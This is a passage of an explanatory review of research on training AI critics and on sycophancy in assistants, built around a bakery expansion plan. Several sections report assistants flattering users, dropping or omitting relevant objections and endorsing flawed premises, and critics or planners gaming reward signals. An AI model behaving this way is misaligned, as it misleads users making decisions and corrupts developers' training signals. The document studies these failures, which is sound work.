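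One example is a story about martial arts and calligraphy. The smaller critic suggested a few separate changes, such as adding a former rival, and the writer made most of them. The larger critic suggested making the symbolism, the rival, the climax and the ending work together. The judge scored the larger critic's comments higher, 9.00 to 8.33, but gave the writer's attempt to follow them only 3.50, compared with 8.75 for the attempt to follow the smaller critic's. A bakery owner could similarly struggle to act on a review that calls for a new market analysis, a different financing structure and a new brand. A question about the bakery's regular customers would be less impressive but easier to act on.

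### Rewarding a better revision

A developer could instead reward the critic when the revised answer is correct, regardless of how the criticism sounds. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Critique-RL* with mathematics problems, where answers can be checked against a key. Depending on the reward, their critics became either too timid or too aggressive.

For example, suppose 70 of 100 answers are right and the critic can't tell which. If it objects to all 100, the writer corrects 9 of the 30 wrong answers but spoils 14 of the 70 right ones, leaving 65 right.

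- **One point for each right answer after revision.** Objecting to everything earns 65 points, while approving everything earns 70. The critic learns to approve.
- **One point for each corrected answer and 0.2 for each right answer that stays right.** Approving everything earns 14 points, while objecting to everything earns 20.2. The critic learns to object, although this leaves fewer right answers.

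A critic that could tell right answers from wrong ones would object only to the 30 that were wrong. That would leave 79 right and earn the most points under either reward, but the critics didn't learn to do this with either one. As training went on, they got better at judging right answers and worse at judging wrong ones, or the reverse.

Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward only for correctly judging whether the original answer is right. In the second, it earns a reward when the revised answer is right, plus a smaller one for continuing to judge the original correctly. A penalty keeps it from drifting far from what it learned in the first stage. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 45.7% without a critic to 58.4% with this one. Two earlier methods that rewarded only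 the revision reached 52.3% and 53.9%. The new critic judged 85% of the original answers correctly, compared with 68% and 71% for the critics trained with the earlier methods.

The first stage penalises false alarms as well as missed errors, which is some reason to think a trained critic won't object to everything, but both stages need the answer key.

### Rewarding both at once

For creative writing and research reports, which have no answer key, a better revision is weak evidence that the criticism helped. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to revise its work without criticism, and its score on WritingBench, a writing test marked out of 100, still rose by 0.97 points. With criticism intended for a different text, the score rose by 0.55 points. Rewarding a critic for any improvement would therefore partly reward it for gains the writer could have made alone.

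Their reward, TAISCORE, tries to credit the critic only for improvements it caused. A judge model reads the task, the first draft, the criticism and the revision together, and gives four diagnostic scores:

- **Validity:** whether the criticism identifies a real and important weakness and suggests something the writer can do about it.
- **Adherence:** whether the writer followed it.
- **Targeted gain:** whether the part it criticised got better.
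- **Faithfulness:** whether the criticism and revision kept to the original task.

The judge then gives a final score from 1 to 10, and only that score is the reward. The diagnostic scores are there to make the judge consider each point first.

The update compares criticisms of the same draft. The critic writes four, the same writer revises the draft separately for each, and the judge scores all four results. The software converts each score into an advantage:

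advantage = (score − average of the four) ÷ standard deviation of the four

Training makes the critic more likely to write criticisms with a positive advantage and less likely to write those with a negative one. Because the draft and the writer are the same each time, a high score can't be due to an easy task or a capable writer.

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues then trained the writer to prefer its improved revisions to its first drafts. In the most complex version, they alternated between training the critic and training the writer for three rounds, so that the critic adapted to the writer's changing weaknesses. The table shows how much one revision helped before the writer had any training, and how well the writer did alone afterwards.

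| Source of criticism | Gain from one revision | Score after training the writer |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.97 | 72.33 (no training) |
| Untrained critic, 120 billion parameters | +1.49 | 75.41 |
| 8-billion critic rewarded for judged quality | +1.90 | 75.18 |
| 8-billion critic rewarded for better revisions | +2.11 | 75.63 |
| 8-billion critic rewarded with TAISCORE | +2.78 | 75.96 |
| The same, trained in alternation with the writer | | 76.72 |

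The combined reward did best, and the whole procedure raised the writer's score from 72.33 to 76.72. But using an untrained critic had already raised the score by 3.08 points, so the special reward and the alternating rounds account for less than a third of the 4.39-point rise. Human readers supported the ranking. On 50 writing tasks, they preferred the alternating version to plain TAISCORE 36 times and preferred plain TAISCORE five times.

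A critic can still exploit this reward by asking for something easy. It can score well with a valid comment that the writer follows and that improves one part of the text, even if the comment ignores the biggest problem. The only safeguard is the judge's view of what is important. For research papers, experts and judge models agreed on significance little more than half the time.

### Teaching models what plans leave out

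A plan may have an answer key if someone has already carried out a similar one. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) made answer keys from published papers. A model extracted from each paper the researchers' original goal and ten things a good plan for that goal must include. In the example they print, about half the items come from the stated goal, and the rest are requirements it doesn't mention. For a system that repeatedly rewrites software instructions, one unstated requirement was a way to determine when to stop. Human experts judged 84% of the items at least necessary for a good plan.

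A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters then wrote research plans without seeing the lists. A frozen copy of the model, which could see the lists, graded each plan, and the reward was the share of list items the plan satisfied. Experts spent 225 hours comparing plans written before and after training. They preferred the new plans 70% of the time and usually found them sounder, but considered them more feasible in only 36% of comparisons because the plans had become more complicated.

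During training, the grader gave the plans higher and higher marks for cost and effort, while a stronger model gave them lower marks on the same criterion. After about 120 training steps, the stronger model's overall marks also stopped rising in line with the grader's. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have raised the grader's marks. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100. They had limited plans to 750 words from the start to keep the model from earning marks through length alone.

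This method trains a model to write better plans, not to question other people's, but its lists of unstated requirements could also be used to train a critic. For example, a developer could collect accounts of businesses that opened a second branch, extract what each owner should have considered, and reward the critic for raising those points about a new plan.

Another approach is to reward a model for asking useful questions. In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025), Huang, Chen and colleagues took professional writing tasks, such as planning maths lessons, and hid the recommended procedure and the required format. A model could ask up to five questions of a simulated user who knew the hidden text. A question earned one point only if the answer drew on a hidden sentence. GPT-4o then wrote the document using the answers. With questions from a trained 7-billion-parameter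 Qwen2.5 model, the documents met 65% of the requirements on average, compared with 51% when GPT-4o asked the questions itself. Training the Qwen model to imitate sample conversations instead lowered its score from 50% to 46%.

In the bakery example, such a model might learn to ask why the owner wants a second shop, and get the useful answer that it is to set up a daughter in business. But the hidden facts are all things the user could have said, so they don't include whether the regulars will switch, which the owner doesn't know. The reward also gives a question about the business plan's font as much credit as one about its purpose, if the hidden text answers both.

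Published research that directly trains models on the assumptions behind a user's plan is hard to find. *BASIS* (2026) comes closest, describing how a model was trained to write down what it thinks the user believes before offering a solution. Getting the belief right counts for 25% of the reward, the solution for 40%, and the user's profile and the format for the rest. The training improved all three kinds of score in all four domains tested, and made the model more likely to reconsider a request instead of just carrying it out. When asked to help with a business's budget, a model trained this way might first write "the owner believes the regulars will stay", but it would still have to work out that the belief is doubtful.

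*InvThink* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of a premortem to the model's own answers. The model lists the harm its reply could do and how to avoid it, then writes the reply. The reward depends only on how safe the final reply is. Nothing checks whether the list was complete or even relevant, so the same method applied to business plans could produce a good answer after a poor premortem.

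### Learning from what happened

Developers can score a model's forecasts against real events once the outcomes are known. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, and later on 100,000 more generated by software. The penalty for each forecast was its Brier score, or squared error. This encourages honest forecasts, because a model that estimates a 70% chance has the lowest expected penalty when it reports 70%.

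The best version scored 0.190 on new questions, where lower is better, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's o1 and 0.151 for market prices. However, the usual training method had pushed forecasts towards certainty. Over 39% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%.

The cause was the division by the standard deviation, which TAISCORE also uses. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, show that in large groups it makes the model aim for the wrong probability:

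q̃(k) ∝ q(k) / σ(k)

Here q(k) is the true chance of outcome k, σ(k) is how much the forecasts' scores vary when k happens, and q̃(k) is the probability of k that training rewards.

Suppose there is a 70% chance that the bakery's regulars stay, and the model's forecasts all fall close to 70%. The errors are small if the regulars stay and large if they switch, so the scores hardly differ in the first case and differ by more than twice as much in the second. Dividing by these spreads therefore gives too much weight to cases where the regulars stay and too little to cases where they switch. The formula now gives a target of about 84%. Once the forecasts reach 84%, the target rises to about 93%, and it keeps rising towards certainty, so a critic trained this way would end up telling the owner that the regulars were sure to stay.

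Leaving out the division largely solves the problem. When Turtel and colleagues did this, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%, but some of the model's answers then turned into gibberish, so they had to add penalties for that.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues also had their model search for its own evidence and forecast each event on several dates, so it learned from 3,965 forecasts of 1,028 events. Its error on questions from March to May 2026 fell from 0.731 to 0.626. Many of these questions had more than two possible answers, so the scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. The model improved both at finding evidence and at judging what it implied. An adviser to the bakery would need both skills to find out how other second shops had fared and work out what that meant for this one.

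Waiting for outcomes is practical when enough questions resolve every day. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes training on live events for eight consecutive days, with forecasts generally improving each day. But Xu et al. (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that rewarding a model for matching a single outcome can encourage reasoning that merely rationalises that outcome. For example, if the bakery's regulars stay because a rival closes, the model may wrongly learn that the distance between the shops never mattered.

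A critic that chooses its own questions could also exploit forecasting rewards by choosing easy ones. It could forecast a 99% chance that the bank will honour the loan and lose almost nothing, whereas an honest 70% forecast about the regulars would lose 0.21 on average. To keep the critic from learning to comment only on near-certainties, the developer would also have to reward questions for their value of information.

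### A reward for the bakery plan

Suppose a developer applies TAISCORE to the bakery plan. The critic writes four reviews, a writer model revises the plan after each one, and a judge scores the results. The scores here are invented:

| Review | What the revised plan adds | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flour prices may rise | A fixed-price contract | 8 | +1.60 |
| The regulars may switch, so ask 50 of them before signing | A sentence about customer loyalty | 5 | 0 |
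| A list of 15 risks | A line about each | 4 | −0.53 |
| The plan looks sound | Nothing | 3 | −1.07 |

The critic learns to warn about flour because the writer can address that warning by revising the plan. It learns nothing from having found the fatal premise, since the writer can't go and ask 50 customers. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues saw a similar problem in their own examples, where the writer failed to act on comments that called for information it didn't have. But a plan's owner may need that kind of comment most.

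A judge that understood the business would give the flour review a low mark, but the reward would then be only as good as the judge's sense of what matters, which is the skill the developer is trying to teach. The judge could also reward a revision that doesn't fix the problem. If the writer responds to the warning about the regulars by adding "a loyalty card will keep existing customers at the first shop", the plan looks safer but the owner faces the same risk.

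The developer could use the first stage of *Critique-RL*, with matched plans as the answer key. The critic earns one point for questioning the premise about the regulars when the shops are a mile apart, and another for not questioning it when they are 20 miles apart. A critic that always objects or never objects earns only one point, so it has to tell the plans apart to earn both. To discourage long lists of objections, the developer could count only the first. A later stage could reward the critic for suggesting a check that would settle the question, instead of for changes a writer model can make to the text.

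A critic trained on matched plans sees only the weaknesses that their author thought to plant, but it may learn to find others. CriticGPT's training on code helped it to criticise other kinds of answer, and a model that Goel and colleagues trained on medical research goals also wrote better plans for machine learning. Neither experiment tested whether a critic trained on plans for shops would notice an unstated assumption in a plan to emigrate.

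The developer would eventually need real outcomes to check whether the critic's warnings were right. Turtel and colleagues started with 10,000 questions that had already been settled. To build a similar collection of business plans, the developer would need thousands of owners to record their assumptions before opening and report back a year or more later. Even then, an owner who took the critic's advice and chose a different site would never know whether the regulars would have switched.

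## Does training on user approval work against criticism?

The bakery owner will probably use a general assistant rather than a specially trained critic. The assistant's developer has trained it partly on what people like. If people like agreement, this training could teach the assistant not to point out the plan's assumption about the regulars. Researchers have found evidence for each step, but the effects vary a good deal and are often small.

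### How a small preference can grow

Suppose an assistant drafts two replies to the owner. Both tidy the budget equally well, but only one points out that the plan depends on the regulars switching. The raters can't check whether they will, and a few find the objection discouraging, so 56% choose the reply that leaves it out.

A preference model then learns to predict such choices. It gives each reply a score, and the gap between two scores determines how likely raters are to prefer reply A to reply B:

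P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

To match the 56%, the silent reply must score about 0.24 higher.

Reinforcement learning then makes the assistant more likely to write high-scoring replies, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The best trade-off between the two multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by:

e^((score of A − score of B) / β)

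Here β is the strength of the penalty. If the assistant originally mentioned the regulars half the time and β is 0.1, training raises the odds that it leaves them out from 1 to about 11, so it leaves them out 92% of the time. The raters were almost evenly split, but the trained assistant nearly always gives the kind of reply that the slight majority preferred.

The same arithmetic would favour criticism if 56% of raters preferred the warning, so a lot depends on what raters actually choose.

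### What raters choose

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or closer to the user's views. A statistical model used the labels to predict which reply the raters had chosen, and was right 71.3% of the time. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

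"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the preference model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. A persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored lower than a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also chose the truthful reply less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. On this evidence, raters should prefer "losing 8% of your sales to the new shop would use up the £2,000 you have to spare" to "this plan is risky".

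Optimising replies with the preference model had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the assistant became less likely to repeat a user's mistakes. But Claude 2 became more likely to repeat them during reinforcement learning. It was already somewhat sycophantic before then, so earlier training probably contributed.

Anthropic's raters may not be typical, either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how agreeable the replies were in three datasets in which people chose between replies. Crowdworkers made the choices in HH-RLHF, visitors to a public website made those in Chatbot Arena, and people from five countries made those in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture different values. The table shows how often the preferred reply was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

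| Claims in the user's message | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The third row is probably the closest to the bakery plan, since it includes plans and nobody can yet verify the premise about the regulars. In that row, raters in two of the datasets leaned towards agreement, while raters in the third leaned slightly against it. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. This could still cause trouble, because a model that gets approval for agreeing with sound plans may learn to agree in general. The researchers didn't train a model on these choices, so they couldn't measure how often that happens.

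### Leaving the objection out

In the bakery case, the assistant would probably please the owner by leaving something out. Bhattacharjee and colleagues place replies on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The fifth point, between a neutral reply and implicit validation, is "omission", which means skipping a relevant concern because raising it would be uncomfortable.

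In one example, a user plans to borrow $50,000 to invest in cryptocurrency. The assistant raises concerns, and the user replies that they have done their research and only want help finding good rates. The assistant then says that the user has clearly thought it through and suggests credit unions and online lenders. It has dropped its objection even though nothing the user said makes the investment safer.

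*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* describes a related fault, "premise endorsement", which is accepting a flawed assumption and building on it. Sharma and colleagues had already measured something similar by asking five assistants to analyse 15 famous poems, each attributed to the wrong poet. The assistants could identify the real poet when asked, but they often wrote the analysis without correcting the mistake.

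It is hard to measure how often assistants fail to mention a premise when the user hasn't stated it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader starts from the claims in a user's message, then checks how the reply treats each one. The bakery owner never claims that the regulars will stay, so a grader could miss that premise, as an assistant might.

### Rubrics and user profiles

Replacing human raters with a model doesn't necessarily remove the pressure to agree with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write marking rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric penalised replies that "challenge the user's position". The social harmony rubric rewarded replies that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user was wrong.

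They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on rubrics that emphasised 20 such values, and on matching rubrics that emphasised the opposite. After 10 training steps, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than those trained on the opposite. After 1,000 steps the gap was 3.0 points (39.9% against 36.9%). The researchers had chosen values likely to increase inappropriate agreement. Among 20 values picked at random, some increased it and others reduced it. A well-meant rubric can therefore teach inappropriate agreement, but the experiment didn't measure how often developers' rubrics do so.

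Information about the user had a larger effect. Across 14 models, placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference.

Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of users who seemed closed to criticism and 14.0% of those who seemed open to it. The profiles and messages were synthetic, so the figures don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. Still, a bakery owner might get a more candid answer by turning off the assistant's memory and saying that criticism is welcome.

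### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days. OpenAI said the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably added to the sycophancy. This was an early assessment of several simultaneous changes, so it doesn't show how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

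OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users. A model that has become better at winning approval will score better in a trial that measures approval.

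The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. In its first statement about the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

In its fuller account a few days later, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and take its testers' impressions more seriously. It also committed to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even when user trials looked good.

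The main problem with using thumbs-up data for plans is timing. An owner who dislikes a warning about regular customers can press thumbs-down at once, but one who got no warning won't know for months that there was a problem, and by then is unlikely to go back and rate the reply.

### How people rate an assistant that disagrees

A survey cited by Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that people mentioned truthfulness more than any other value they wanted from AI. Naveed and Fain tested whether people also reward it in use. They gave GPT-5.4-mini one of three sets of instructions, or none:

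- **Objective:** judge claims on their merits, disagree when appropriate, and stay respectful.
- **Soft-sycophantic:** support the user and raise concerns only gently.
- **Hard-sycophantic:** agree and validate, even at the cost of accuracy.
- **Baseline:** no special instructions.

In one study, 200 people each discussed three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one version of the assistant. In another, 198 people each wrote two emails and revised them using feedback from one version. The researchers also ran each version through standard tests. The first two columns of results below come from those tests, and the other two come from the studies with people.

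| Version | Correct after repeated pressure | Accepted the user's framing | Discussions that lowered confidence | Gain in email score, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 20.3% | 13.9% | 0.34 |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 50.5% | 3.6% | 0.29 |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | 58.8% | 7.0% | 0.32 |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | 71.6% | 9.7% | 0.24 |

People liked the objective version least. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.78 points below the baseline for respect, 0.64 below for satisfaction and 0.52 below for trust. But the final emails were about equally good in all four groups.

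The ratings of the baseline and the two sycophantic versions didn't differ significantly. This suggests that making an ordinary assistant more sycophantic gains little approval, but making it more objective loses some. Training on such ratings would therefore do little to make an assistant more sycophantic than the baseline, but would discourage it from becoming more objective.

Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so their study doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. The question about the four-day week has no correct answer, so people who disliked the objective version weren't rejecting a useful correction. They may also have disliked its tone. A bakery owner who learns that the plan could lose £400 a month if a tenth of sales move might be more grateful.

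### Agreeable advice and people's judgement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about personal conflicts. They found that 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini, affirmed what users had done 49% more often than human advisers did. When members of a Reddit forum had agreed that someone was in the wrong, the models still sided with that person 51% of the time.

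They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an assistant over eight rounds. Those who received sycophantic advice rated themselves 25% to 62% more in the right, depending on the experiment, and were 10% to 28% less willing to repair the relationship. They still trusted the sycophantic assistant more and were more willing to use it again. In the preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that participants rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality in both of the experiments it covered.

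The preprint also offers a possible explanation. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view. A similar reply about the bakery would discuss the owner's hopes and budget without considering what the customers might do. People can't easily mark a reply down for leaving out something they hadn't thought of.

Making the assistant less chatty would probably not help. In one experiment, sycophantic advice affected people's judgement whether its style was warm and human or neutral and machine-like.

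### Do users want validation?

Models may flatter people partly because they misjudge what people want. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues asked models to describe what a user was probably looking for (*Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, 2026). For questions about personal problems, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the descriptions.

They also asked people what kind of support they would expect in response to the same questions. For questions that invited reassurance without directly asking for it, people chose comfort or validation over information in 94% of answers when the question was for another person, compared with 58% when it was for an AI. For posts from the Reddit forum, the figures were 68% and 54%. The researchers suggest that models learn from conversations between people and don't adjust for users who expect something different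 from a machine.

Even with an AI, though, more than half the answers were comfort or validation. The two groups also answered slightly different questions, since one judged what somebody else was seeking and the other imagined asking the question themselves. In a second task with closer wording, people still expected more information and practical help from an AI.

These results are compatible with the low ratings for the objective assistant, because people may expect an AI to be objective and still enjoy hearing that they are right. The combination could be harmful, because Cheng, Lee and colleagues found that sycophantic advice had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. A bakery owner who thinks of the assistant as an impartial analyst may take its praise as evidence that the plan is sound.

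### Changing what the model assumes

If a model flatters people because it assumes they want validation, a developer could change that assumption. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues tried this on two Llama models. They trained probes to find the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponded to each of nine assumptions about the user. They then pushed the activity along one of those directions while the model wrote its reply:

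new state = old state + α × direction

Weakening the assumption that the user wanted emotional support or validation (negative α) generally made the replies less validating. Strengthening the assumption that the user wanted information or practical help (positive α) also made the model slightly less likely to accept the user's framing.

This remedy lowered the replies' quality scores, assigned by a separate model, by at most about 10%, compared with more than 50% when the researchers pushed directly against sycophancy. Unexpectedly, the models hedged more when the researchers strengthened the assumption that the user wanted objectivity.

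The method did little to make models correct false beliefs about cancer. The researchers suggest that changing what a model assumes about the user can't supply medical knowledge it lacks. By the same reasoning, the method could lead an assistant to mention the regulars only if the assistant had already noticed the problem.

### Separating agreement from praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives good reasons to doubt that cutting out an assistant's compliments makes it more candid. The researchers compared a model's internal activity when it agreed with a false claim, agreed with a true one, or praised the user. For each behaviour, they calculated a direction from the average difference in activity between replies with and without it. They could then add that direction to the model's activity using the same formula.

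Each behaviour had its own direction. Steering Qwen3-30B along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed how often it agreed with false claims by 16.6 percentage points on average, while neither of the other behaviours changed by much more than one point. An assistant that stops calling the second shop a brilliant idea may therefore still fail to mention the plan's assumption about the regulars.

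The separation also means a developer could, in principle, reduce agreement with false claims without reducing agreement with true ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues warn that a crude attempt to suppress sycophancy could reduce both. Their main evidence comes from simple arithmetic and facts the model could already state correctly. In those tests they increased sycophantic agreement instead of reducing it, because the model hardly ever showed it to begin with. The separation was weaker but still present on a harder set of questions. Nobody knows the truth about the bakery's regulars yet, so it is less clear that a model could separate the two kinds of agreement in that case.

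### Rating the reply a year later

A more direct remedy would be to ask the owner to rate the reply once they know what happened. Suppose the owner would give a silent reply 4.4 out of five on the day, and 3.8 to one that warns about the regulars. A year later, the ratings depend on what the regulars did. These figures are invented:

| Reply | Regulars stay (75% chance) | Regulars switch (25% chance) | Average |
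|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 4.4 | 1.0 | 3.55 |
| Warning | 3.8 | 5.0 | 4.10 |

The warning now gets the higher rating on average. With these ratings, it does so whenever the chance of the regulars switching is above about 13%, so the assistant wouldn't learn to warn about everything. A warning about flour wouldn't raise the average rating, because the owner would be about as happy with either reply whether or not the price rose.

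As with training a critic on outcomes, the developer would have to wait for results from many owners, including those whose shops had closed. An owner whose regulars did switch might blame the weather and still give a good mark to the reply that didn't mention the assumption, so the developer would do better to collect sales figures than to ask whether the owner was satisfied.

A developer could avoid the wait by having a model simulate the year and showing raters the result. But a model that overlooked the regulars when it read the plan might also leave them out of the simulation.

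### Needless disagreement

All these remedies could make a model object too often. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also treat unwarranted challenges as a fault, but their main measure doesn't include them. Their test messages contain claims that are false, disputed or impossible to verify, but no valid ones, so a model that objected to everything would get an excellent score. If inappropriate agreement drops after a change in training, the model could have better judgement or could just be objecting more to everything. A test that included sound plans, such as the bakery plan with the shops 20 miles apart, would show which.

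The objective assistant that Naveed and Fain tested doesn't seem to oppose users by default. In a test with two possible answers, it took the user's side 54.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected of an assistant that ignored the user's opinion. But people who discussed policies with it moved about 0.36 points further towards disagreeing with the proposals than people who used the baseline, and more of them lost confidence. Because the policy questions had no correct answer, this could mean either that the assistant raised good points they hadn't considered or that it argued against whatever they brought up.

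## Do people change their plans when an assistant objects?

People who talked to Naveed and Fain's objective assistant shifted their opinions a little, but an opinion about a four-day week doesn't commit anyone to acting on it. The bakery owner could agree that the regulars might switch and still sign the lease. To learn whether objections help, researchers have to record what people decide, which flawed plans they accept, or how their businesses fare. A few have done so, mostly with made-up decisions, and the assistant often did several other things besides objecting.

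### Helping a group share what it knows

Sometimes a colleague already knows about the weakness in a plan. The employee who serves the bakery's Saturday queue may know that half of those customers walk over from the neighbourhood where the new shop would open. Psychologists study this situation with a "hidden profile" task, in which each member of a group receives only some of the facts and the group must combine them to find the best option.

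In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) gave 281 groups of five people ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. Each member's own facts favoured the same wrong city. Some groups had no help, some saw a single message encouraging them to share information, some had a human facilitator, and some had GPT-4o. GPT-4o drew out quiet members and kept track of pros and cons, but it didn't argue against anything.

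Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than unassisted groups. They chose the best city 23% of the time, compared with 31% for unassisted groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The main problem was that groups made poor use of what they heard. 63% of the groups with GPT-4o would have chosen the best city if they had added up the pros and cons they mentioned. Their choices depended more on what they heard about the city they had favoured from the start than on what they heard about the best one.

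Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had more success with GPT-5. They asked 138 groups of three to choose between three candidates for a university post. The model could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member, or play devil's advocate by presenting an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. It had no access to the candidates' ratings. In some groups each member had a private assistant, and in others everyone saw the same messages. Under each arrangement, 26 of 46 groups (56.5%) chose the correct candidate, compared with 15 of 46 (32.6%) without help.

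Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between these two results, but the experiments differed in several ways that might:

| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Members' first preferences | All for the same wrong city | Each for a different candidate |
| How to identify the best option | Members weighed the facts themselves | Members knew to count "exceptional" ratings |
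| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| When the model spoke | Every 90 seconds, or when addressed | When it judged that a message would help |
| Devil's advocate | No | Yes |
| What counted as success | A majority chose the best option | All three members chose it |

The first row may matter most. When three people's facts favour three different candidates, one person already leans towards the right candidate, so the assistant only has to keep the group considering that candidate. In the groups choosing a city, nobody had a reason to favour the best option until others shared their facts. A bakery owner planning alone is more like the members of those groups.

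Groups with GPT-5 were also much more likely to vote unanimously (last row), so part of the gain could have come from a lone holdout joining a majority that was already right. That would still be useful, but it isn't what people usually hope for from a devil's advocate.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of objecting. Nearly everyone with GPT-5 saw a summary, and most also saw a devil's advocate message. To separate the two effects, researchers would need some groups that received the summaries and prompts without the objections. The assistant also succeeded without knowing anything about the candidates because the group already had the facts between them, whereas a bakery owner planning alone may not have the facts the plan depends on.

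### Objections from a machine

In 2024, Chun-Wei Chiang, Zhuoran Lu, Zhuoyan Li and Ming Yin built an early AI devil's advocate for groups that were already getting recommendations from another AI model. The devil's advocate argued against either the recommendation or the majority's opinion. They found some evidence that arguing against the recommendation helped groups judge when to rely on it. Chiang and Yin later helped run the hiring experiment.

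*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant designed mainly to object. The researchers put 48 people into groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", and told them that the seniors would decide whether the junior received a bonus. Each group held two discussions, one to choose an employee to promote and one to choose a contractor to hire. The instructions led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior a bolder one. In one of the discussions, GPT-4o posted a counterargument to the majority's view after about every eight messages. People were more satisfied with the discussion and its outcome when GPT-4o posted these counterarguments.

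Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, reported the decisions of groups totaling 96 people. Overall, decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time, and the counterarguments did little to change them. This study seems to include the earlier study's groups, since the juniors' scores with the counterarguments match to two decimal places. It therefore isn't independent confirmation that people like the objections.

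The decisions had no correct answer, so seniors who stuck to their choice weren't necessarily wrong. But some apparently dismissed the objections because they came from an AI. One said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

In half of the 24 groups, the junior could also send a private message to GPT-4o, which reworded and posted it as its own opinion. The researchers hoped this would make it safer to disagree. But juniors' ratings of how safe they felt averaged 3.17 out of seven, compared with 4.25 without the AI. Some said the group had overlooked the ideas they sent through the AI. People who sincerely disagree tend to be more persuasive than people playing devil's advocate, but the seniors had no way of knowing that the dissent GPT-4o posted was a junior's sincere view.

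If owners discount an assistant's opinion in the same way, the assistant would do better to refer them to someone they trust, such as the person who serves the bakery's customers on Saturdays.

### Asking people to find the assumption

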